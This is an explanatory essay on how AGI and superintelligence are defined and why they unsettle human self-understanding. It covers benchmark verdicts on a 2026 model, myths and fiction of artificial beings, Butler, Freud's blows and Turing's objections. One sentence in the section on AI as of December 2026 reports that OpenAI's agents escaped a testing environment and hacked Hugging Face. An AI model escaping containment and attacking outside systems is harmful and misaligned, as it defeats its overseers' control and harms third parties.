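# Why artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are seen as world-changing and as a challenge to human self-understanding

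## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what needs explaining

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. For decades nobody knew how to build such machines, and few people outside research and science fiction used either term. In 2026 company presidents announce that AGI has arrived, and philosophers argue in the journal *Nature* about how it affects humanity's place in the world. The discussion is partly about a powerful new technology, but a surprising amount of it is about what is still special in people if a machine can do what they do.

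### The definitions

The best-known definition of AGI based on economic work is in the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system qualifies, whatever its method, if it works largely by itself and does better than people, not just as well, at more than half of that work.

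Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI by the range of human abilities, as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. From it they derive ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. They leave out physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A machine that lacked one of the ten abilities could therefore fail this test and still take over most paid work, if it could do that work without the missing ability.

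The standard reference on superintelligence is the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His early definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Bostrom left open what such an intellect consists of and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he compares the intellect with humans in general rather than with the best of them.

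People often confuse AGI with superintelligence. The journalist George Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate but general, since a user could ask them about anything.

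### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The rest of this section therefore considers a few definitions.

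Astra has not been shown to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter. It scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't measure what share of paid work Astra does better than the people who now do it. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) reviewed the public evidence the day after the launch, found no proof that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and called it "proto-AGI".

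The test of human abilities is also inconclusive, for a different reason. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* compares this defect to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Since the ten domains are weighted equally, a system that scores zero on memory storage cannot exceed 90% overall. Astra's ability to remember what it learned days earlier therefore matters more here than its mathematics.

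A third kind of definition is based on learning. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote for itself. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before launching the test, the foundation's staff had wrongly guessed that this kind of efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. They still decline to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike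 the real world.

Others readily conclude that AI has already reached general intelligence. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a report by the consultancy Forrester, which sells advice on such questions, finds that Astra meets the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had reached the same conclusion about AI seven months before Astra existed, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson, writing about the comment for the University of California, describes their ladder of evidence. On the lowest rung, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. On the next, it wins gold at academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top rung is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve, and the four scholars argue that a machine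 shouldn't have to reach it to count as generally intelligent.

Hardly anyone would call Astra a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher who has used it, told Musser that he could do everything it does, only more slowly.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance and failed under those based on the whole profile of abilities or on efficient learning. It was undecided under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves little weight, but the verdicts on Astra vary in much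 the same way. Aguilera Briones concludes that further progress will not necessarily settle the disagreement. That may be right, although a system that met all of these definitions would leave much less to dispute.

### The human measuring rod

All these definitions compare the machine with humans, but not with the same humans. OpenAI uses workers, Hendrycks and colleagues a well-educated adult, ARC Prize the median of about 500 members of the public, and Bostrom the best human brains. Google DeepMind uses several comparisons at once. On its scale, as Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats half of the people skilled at a task, an "expert" one beats 90% of them, and a superintelligence beats everybody. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI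 era' is here. Experts disagree*.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the choice of humans. Johnson objects that OpenAI's charter favors economic productivity over care, ethical judgment and responsibility. Anyone who says a machine has reached the human level has already decided which human abilities count toward that level. A claim about AGI is therefore also a claim about people, and it can offend even those who have no opinion about software.

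Philosophers have run into the same problem. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out an awkward step in the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans, even though their own definition is centered on humans. Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection. He argues that people understand intelligence first from their own case and extend the word to others who seem to be doing something similar in a similar way. A gigantic look-up table could supply all the right answers without any intelligence. If that is correct, no test score could settle whether a machine is intelligent, because a score records only answers.

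A few researchers have tried to avoid using humans as the standard. The AGI Society lists one such test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test of José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates its own environments and can suit agents of very different levels and speeds. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but nearly everyone still measures from it.

### Tool, successor, mirror

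People may talk about AGI as a tool, as a successor to humans, or as a way for humans to understand themselves, and they often switch between these views without saying so.

A tool serves purposes that people set. OpenAI describes AI this way when it predicts that people will create economic opportunities for themselves by exploring "what these new tools can do". Elsewhere, it says that better AI makes the human role more important because somebody has to decide what is worth doing. Critics of the industry also describe AI as a tool, but they use the description against AI companies. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, insists that AI is a human-directed tool so that the companies that build and deploy it cannot shift responsibility onto the machine.

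A successor takes over the position that humans now hold. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that biological brains "might cease to be the predominant nexus of Earthly intelligence". In a more recent account, Musser says the early AGI researchers fully expected machines to pass the human level and keep going, because they saw no reason to think of humans as the pinnacle of intelligence.

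People use AI as a mirror in which to examine themselves. *Waiting for the Singularity* (2026), a paper for the November meeting of the American Academy of Religion, calls AI an "extimate" technology, a word that joins "external" and "intimate". People put their most intimate cultural products into the machine, and it returns them in a form that seems to belong to someone else. On this account, much of what people say about the future of AI comes from how they imagine themselves.

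### Where AI stands in December 2026

AGI is no longer discussed only as a distant prospect. OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Within days of the launch, according to AGI Society, OpenAI proposed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model had generated the proof and that Astra had then helped to formalize and verify it. In November METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the pace of improvement inside the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled since late 2025, mostly because AI agents now help with the research. The dangers have become concrete too. In July, according to Information Age, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform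 Hugging Face. Abilities remain uneven, as the score on AutomationBench shows, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

### What needs explaining

Asking why AGI and superintelligence hold so much attention is more neutral than asking why people are fixated on them, because "fixation" implies that the attention is excessive, which has to be shown first. *Waiting for the Singularity* infers the excess from a gap between AI's uneven abilities and the panic, awe or hope with which people respond. But a strong response can still be justified if AI's strong abilities matter enough or its weak ones are improving fast. Judging the attention excessive requires some estimate of how much the subject deserves, which depends on how likely large changes are and how much they would matter. The attention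 has several possible explanations, and most of them can apply to the same person, who may see superintelligence in a film, invest in companies trying to build it, and correctly believe that it is coming.

Inherited stories are one possible explanation. Rehak suggests that science fiction helps keep AGI in discussion, citing HAL 9000 and the Terminator among other examples. Musser's news article on Astra opens with the fictional dates on which HAL and Skynet came to life, though this may be only decoration. The explanation would gain support if today's hopes and fears followed the old plots even where the technology does not, or if people raised on different stories reacted differently to the same machines.

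Another possible explanation is that religious patterns of thought have survived in secular form. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the singularity humanity's "destiny". The singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast for people to predict or control. A resemblance to religion is weak evidence on its own, since an accurate forecast of an enormous event would also sound like prophecy. Better evidence would be people who keep believing after the predicted dates have passed and regardless of technical news, or ideas that can be traced from religious writers to engineers.

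Another explanation is threatened uniqueness. Mikhail Belkin, a co-author of the *Nature* comment, told Erika Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism". Musser recalls that the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after each advance, as it did with chess and Go. The moving criterion is this habit of no longer counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. The habit fits threatened uniqueness, but it could also mean that chess turned out to need less intelligence than people had supposed. Experiments can separate the two explanations. If people are defending their uniqueness, news of AI progress should change which traits they call essentially human, and it should trouble them even when their income is safe.

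Another explanation, which relies less on psychology, is commercial and political interest. Walsh says that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and Aguilera Briones notes that whoever sets the definition can move valuations and trigger or defer regulation. Warnings can also serve commercial interests. Fisher and Severini cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. If this explanation is right, talk of AGI should increase around funding rounds and political fights, and people with a stake should make larger claims than equally informed people without one. Goertzel's memory of the 1990s suggests that this is not the full explanation. He says that anyone who talked about building thinking machines then was seen as "a nutcase", yet some researchers kept talking about it.

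The remaining explanation is that real progress warrants the attention. If so, attention should rise with measured ability, well-informed people with nothing to gain should be among the most attentive, and forecasts that once sounded wild should look better with time. But Fisher and Severini find that people who dispute whether AGI will transform society disagree less about the technology than about history: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress accelerates or levels off. They report that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his own fear of extinction to being "mildly depressed". So two people can read the same benchmark results and still disagree about how much attention they justify. However, Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and some of what people then judged by temperament is now documented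 fact.

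## Stories of artificial beings, from ancient myth to film

People have told stories about artificial minds for more than 2,500 years. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces them back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which Hephaestus, the god of metalworking, makes golden handmaidens who can think, speak and help him at his forge. Nobody in the poem fears them. Stories of a servant that turns on its maker came much later, and some of the older stories cited as examples are about something else.

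### Servants and rebels

Talos is a bronze giant who guards Crete. In the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BC, he patrols the shore and throws boulders at approaching ships, which is why the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) calls him "the first killer robot". A single vein runs through him and ends under a thin membrane at the ankle. The sorceress Medea bewitches him so that he scrapes the ankle on a rock, and his life-giving fluid runs out like molten lead. In one version in the handbook of myths attributed to Apollodorus, Medea instead promises to make Talos immortal and then pulls out the nail that seals the vein. Talos never disobeys anyone and threatens only strangers, but in this version Medea kills him by exploiting his very human wish to go on living.

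Medieval Europeans were suspicious of people who made automata. Western craftsmen had lost the skill of building them, while Byzantine and Arab engineers had kept it, so Europeans associated the machines with foreigners and infidels. The scholar Roger Bacon was rumored to own a bronze head that could answer any question. Cave and Dihal note that stories about the head end with somebody destroying it, with the moral that no mortal should have such power.

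In Jewish tradition, a golem is a figure of earth or clay that a learned man brings to life with sacred letters or the name of God. The Talmud tells of a rabbi, Rava, who made a man and sent him to a colleague, who spoke to the man, got no answer, and told him to return to dust. The golem of Prague is said to be the work of Judah Loew, a real rabbi who died in 1609, although writers seem to have linked him to the legend in print only in the nineteenth century. In the legend, Loew makes a clay servant and puts a slip of paper bearing God's name in its mouth. He removes the slip before each Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets, the golem runs wild, and he has to tear the slip out. In Yudl Rosenberg's 1909 version, the golem protects Prague's Jews from false accusations of ritual murder.

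This golem causes disaster because its operator makes a mistake with a powerful machine, not because it has a grievance or a plan, so the legend matches some present-day worries better than most films do. The maker learns that he can copy a person's body and labor but not speech, which belongs to beings with souls. Large language models reversed this order, since they could talk before they could do much work.

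In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein hopes to defeat death and imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator, rather than a servant. He runs away as soon as the creature opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a crack in a wall, reads *Paradise Lost*, and finds that people attack him on sight. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor, and he asks for a companion. Victor begins to build one, then tears her apart because he fears the two might have children who would endanger humanity. The creature, who has already killed Victor's young brother, then kills Victor's friend and bride.

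Isaac Asimov later called the fear that creations will turn on their creators the "Frankenstein complex". The name is a little unfair to Shelley's novel, which can be read just as easily as a warning against abandoning such a being as against making one. Shelley gives the creature reason, language and sympathy, but people still don't accept him as human. Victor, who has every human ability, neglects the creature he has made.

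Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) has the full plot of artificial servants who revolt. It introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. Their first inventor wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. A younger engineer in the family simplified the design, leaving out whatever a worker doesn't need, and a company sells the robots all over the world. The company's general manager, Domin, expects them to make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. The robots would easily meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only economically valuable work.

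Domin gets his wish, and people stop working and then stop having children. Helena, a visitor who came to liberate the robots and stayed to marry Domin, persuades one of the scientists to make them more like people. Some of the altered robots decide that they should rule. They kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands. But Helena has burned the formula for making robots, and they can't reproduce. In the last act two robots fall in love, each offers to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. The robots were rational and productive from the beginning, and by the end Čapek has also given them the love and self-sacrifice that had distinguished humans from them.

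Cave and Dihal attribute the revolt plot's persistence to people's conflicting desire for beings that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant needs a mind of its own, but then it may not want to serve. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal puts this in terms of autonomy, arguing that the qualities machines would need to fulfill human hopes also allow them to refuse. This explanation works well for *R.U.R.* and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but not for Talos or the golem, who have no opinion about their status.

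### Butler's machines

On June 13, 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". The writer, who signed himself Cellarius, was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became known as a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, Butler had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony and had already published a dialogue about it.

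Butler's letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, begins by observing that machines have advanced far faster than animals or plants ever changed, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has followed the animal kingdom, as animals followed plants. Evolution needs some process of selection, and people select machines by keeping and improving the ones that serve them. Butler also finds a fossil record in the history of timepieces, where watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

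People are also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. This may be comfortable, he thinks, since machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and so will treat people kindly. That kindness depends on machines being unable to reproduce by themselves, though Butler notes that they already help to make other machines. Every day, he adds, more people spend their lives tending them. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

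Butler's letter of a few pages contains much of the later debate. He describes people losing control gradually, by buying many useful machines and without any revolt, a scenario that AI researchers now call gradual disempowerment. He includes both the proposal to stop the machines' development and the reply that it is too late. He also presents the machines as worthy successors, free of envy, greed and guilt, whom humans look up to. In his account, humans are protected because machines need them to multiply, but that protection is weaker now that AI agents help with AI research. Butler doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would quickly leave human intelligence behind. He expects the change to take ages. Nor does he consider that a machine might have a goal that conflicts with human survival.

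One objection to Butler's argument is that people who select machines for usefulness should get obedient machines, just as dog breeders got obedient dogs. Butler's answer is that people can become unable to live without a useful machine even if it never disobeys them. This supports his claim that humans will serve machines better than his claim that machines will succeed them. He was also partly joking, as his remarks on courtship between steam engines suggest. Little more than two years later, in 1865, he argued almost the reverse in the same newspaper, describing tools as extra limbs and a human being as a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

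### The fourth blow

Butler introduced his letter as something that might "humble our pride". Sigmund Freud listed such humiliations in a 1917 essay, *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis*. Copernicus took away humanity's place at the center of the universe, and Darwin its separate origin from the animals. Freud then told people, through psychoanalysis, that they did not even control their own minds, because much of what goes on there is unconscious. In his phrase, the ego "is not master in its own house". He thought this last blow probably hurt the most, and he offered it as a reason people resisted his theory.

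The historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to Freud's list in a 1967 article, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which he later expanded into a book. Following the psychologist Jerome Bruner, he described Freud's blows as closing supposed gaps in nature. Copernicus and later physicists joined the earth to the heavens, Darwin joined humans to animals, and Freud joined the rational mind to the irrational one. Mazlish argued that the remaining gap, between humans and machines, was closing too, because humans had evolved together with their tools and because the same scientific concepts now explained how both brains and computers worked.

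Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposes a different fourth item. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he credits Alan Turing with removing humans from the center of the world of information, where only they had been able to process information logically. Floridi doesn't believe that computers think. In his account, machines that understand nothing could still take away people's special position by doing well at tasks that used to require thought, whereas Mazlish's argument depends on humans and machines being similar in kind.

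The computer seems out of place on this list. If Copernicus, Darwin and Freud were right, they described what had been true all along, and a ban on astronomy would not have changed the earth's place in the universe. The computer is a human invention, so people can take pride in it and could have decided not to build it. Unlike those discoveries, it can also compete with people.

Still, building something can lead to a discovery. A machine that plays grandmaster chess shows that grandmaster chess doesn't require a human brain, which was true before anyone built the machine. To that extent, AI is a discovery like Darwin's. But it is narrower than Mazlish's, because it shows that another process can produce the same results and leaves open whether human thought works the same way. The gigantic look-up table, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, raises the same difficulty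 for inferring a mind from its output.

Freud's own list is also questionable. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas, pointed out in *The Great Copernican Cliché* (2001) that many people before Copernicus regarded the center of the universe as its lowest and dirtiest place, so moving Earth away from it could be seen as raising Earth's status. Freud also stood to benefit from treating disagreement with him as injured vanity. People who doubt that a chatbot is intelligent may now face the same charge. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* describes AI as "upsetting to our self-image" and suggests that even the phrase "human-centered AI" partly expresses hopes and fears about losing control. That may be correct as psychology, but it doesn't settle whether the doubters are wrong about the chatbot.

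### Four hopes and their fears

Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The hope for a much longer life (immortality) comes with the fear of losing one's identity (inhumanity), and the hope for freedom from work (ease) comes with the fear of becoming redundant (obsolescence). Machines that satisfy every desire (gratification) could make people redundant to each other (alienation), and machines that give their owners power over others (dominance) could turn on those owners (uprising). In each pair, whether people get what they hoped for or what they feared depends on their control of the machines.

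Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is about gratification and alienation. Theodore, a lonely man in the middle of a divorce, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha. She is funny, attentive and always available, and he falls in love with her. His former wife says that he wants a partner without having to deal with anything real. Then Samantha tells him that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with 641 of them. She can be a good companion only because she has interests of her own, and they eventually lead her to leave him. The film is a version of the robot revolt in which no one is physically hurt. After she leaves, Theodore writes an apology to his former wife and goes to find a human friend. According to the NZ Herald, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has nevertheless talked about *Her* as a model for real AI.

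Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) examined whether the public shares these hopes and fears, using an online survey of 1,078 people weighted to represent the United Kingdom. The 85% who had heard of AI saw eight statements in random order, one for each hope and fear. For each, they said whether they had come across the idea, whether it was likely to come true, and how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 and "excited" a score of 8 to 10.

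| Statement: AI might... | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| replace the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
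| make us prefer AI to people (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| let computers become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The statement about the perfect friend described one "there to listen whenever we need" and mentioned no drawback, yet almost three times as many people were concerned as excited. They apparently thought of the drawback themselves, as the theory of paired hopes and fears predicts.

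The other evidence for the pairs is weaker. Cave and colleagues point out that people had heard of the hope and the fear in each pair at roughly similar rates, but this could reflect news coverage, since newspapers may write more about jobs than about immortality. The statements also differ in strength, from making life easier to living forever, so the survey can't show which hope people value more. The obsolescence statement mentioned relationships as well as jobs, which the researchers admit blurred it with alienation. Because respondents rated eight statements they were given, their ratings can't show that there are eight ideas, or that these are the right ones.

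### Is the fear Western?

The 300 works and the British survey both come from the English-speaking world or close to it, and many people think the fear does too. *Great Expectations*, a study of how experience with robots affects people's expectations of them, repeats this view, saying that evil robots are more popular in Western fiction than in Japan, where robots may also fight on the side of good. People who hold this view often explain the difference by religion, contrasting the Christian belief that only God may create life with Shinto traditions that see spirit in objects.

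The best-known Japanese example is Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952. A scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, and the robot becomes a hero who protects people. In a European legend, René Descartes builds a clockwork copy of his dead daughter, and frightened sailors throw it into the sea. The contrast is incomplete, because the scientist in *Astro Boy* rejects the boy for not growing and sells him to a circus, which is close to what Victor Frankenstein does. Robots also rebel and jail humans in *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, a film in the cheerful *Doraemon* series about a robot cat.

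China has one of the oldest stories of a humanlike machine. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, an artificer named Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king wants to execute Yan Shi, who hurriedly takes the figure apart to prove that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer. Delighted, the king asks whether human skill can equal that of the Creator. The story doesn't punish him for asking, as a European one might have, but he is first alarmed by an artificial man that behaves too much like a real one. The modern writer Xia Jia gives AI a gentler role in *Tongtong's Summer* (2014), where a care robot that a person operates remotely helps an old man and his friends look after each other.

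These examples show that hopeful stories exist in East Asia, but finding out whether fearful ones are rare there would require counting comparable works in each country. Stories also have influence outside the countries where they were made. When Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*, the students referred only to Hollywood and other Western works, and not to Hungarian science fiction.

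Surveys don't support a simple division between East and West. Cave and colleagues mention that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. But when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about robots, the Americans were the most positive, ahead of the Japanese. About half of the participants came from an online community for Sony's robot dog, so they hardly represent their countries. In an Ipsos poll published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Japan was much closer to the United States than to China. If friendly fictional robots made people welcome AI, Japan should have been near the top. The poll asked about everyday products, not superintelligence, but the evidence that fear of AI is specifically Western is weak.

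### Do the stories cause the beliefs?

Many experts assume that stories shape what the public thinks of AI. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence, and mentioned *The Terminator* most often. A British survey gives this view little support. When 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People with less education and income were also less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (39% against 47%), although British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with pictures of the Terminator.

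People can absorb a film without citing it. One of the 60 students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. The students gave different answers when asked what they could imagine and what they expected. They described disasters vividly, often using a film title as shorthand, but their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Most thought the films exaggerated something real. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and the other half after ChatGPT had become common. The later group relied less on films and more on their own use of AI.

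That is good evidence that people picture AI using images from films. It's weaker evidence that films shape their beliefs, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Experiments can provide better evidence by controlling who sees what. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment on 1,000 Americans' views of autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Asking people first about the science fiction they had seen did not increase it in the sample as a whole either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and this opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. Being reminded of the films may therefore have influenced fans. The overall difference between fans and others is weaker evidence of influence,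 since people who already worry about technology may choose to watch such films.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot & Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief befriends his care robot, was shown to 29 of them, and the other 27 watched a science fiction comedy without robots. *Robot & Frank* raised students' sense of knowing what a care robot is by a full point on a five-point scale, and the effect was almost as large two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot hardly changed, though with only 56 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers emphasize an indirect route, in which a clearer idea of the robot leads to a feeling of personal connection and then to more willingness to use it. However, they randomized only the films, so the evidence for the later steps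 is correlational. The experiment also didn't test whether frightening films about robots have similar effects, since *Robot & Frank* is a friendly one.

Stories may matter more through their influence on the people who build AI, a small group that makes important decisions. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler says that fiction written mostly by and for young white men "directly influences AI researchers". Her colleague Dihal adds that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device. These are anecdotes, like Altman's fondness for *Her*, and nobody knows what these people would have built without the books and films.

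A belief can also resemble a story because both come from the same obvious question, such as what happens if a servant stronger and cleverer than its master stops obeying. Butler reached his conclusion from Darwin and steam engines, decades before the first robot film. Carpenter and Young's respondents gave moral and tactical reasons for opposing autonomous weapons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

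Science fiction does have a bias toward disaster, but it comes from the demands of storytelling, not from what AI will do. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, a computational study of the genre, notes that science fiction writers aim mainly to entertain, and several of the Budapest students similarly said that a film needs a conflict. The bias doesn't necessarily make people more afraid. A few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Others thought the scenarios were possible but 100 or 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like film plots.

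## Founders and critics of AI on machine minds and human worth, 1950 to 1985

In 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the thinking machine, an idea familiar from fiction, in a philosophy journal. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) has more pages on why people would refuse to believe in such a machine than on how anyone might build it. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said Turing meant it less as a deep contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to accept that computers could do more than calculate.

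### The imitation game and its objectors

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a computer and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong just as often. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. This is the familiar version, in which the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person.

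Turing wanted to test only the intellect, so he counted it as an advantage that typed messages keep looks, voice and strength out of the game. He admitted that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once through slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might think in a way that doesn't resemble human thought. So a machine that loses may still be thinking, but Turing saw no need to worry about this if a machine could win.

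Two of the nine objections Turing discussed are about human status. According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain, and likewise to a machine. Building such a machine would be no more irreverent than having children. He added that theological arguments did not impress him much, since people had once used verses from Joshua and the Psalms against Copernicus.

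The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Turing said that people seldom put it so openly but that it affects most of those who consider the matter. "We like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior," he wrote, adding that it would be best to show that Man is necessarily superior, because then he couldn't lose his position. He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. Rather than refute the objection, he said consolation would be more appropriate and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

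Turing was right that the objection gives no reason to think the machines impossible. It could still be a reason not to build them, as Butler had concluded in 1863, but Turing's paper does not address that possibility. He took the worry more seriously in 1951, when he warned that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moment, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

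Finding a motive for a belief doesn't refute it, and Turing mostly kept the two tasks separate. He linked the popularity of the theological argument to the wish to be superior, but he also answered the argument directly. A motive matters more when someone asks to be trusted without giving reasons, because the listener then has only that person's judgment to go on. Motives can also count against the other side, since someone who has staked his reputation on thinking machines may want to believe in them. Turing offered no evidence that the idea of thinking machines bothers intellectuals more than other people, and psychologists ran experiments on the subject only much later.

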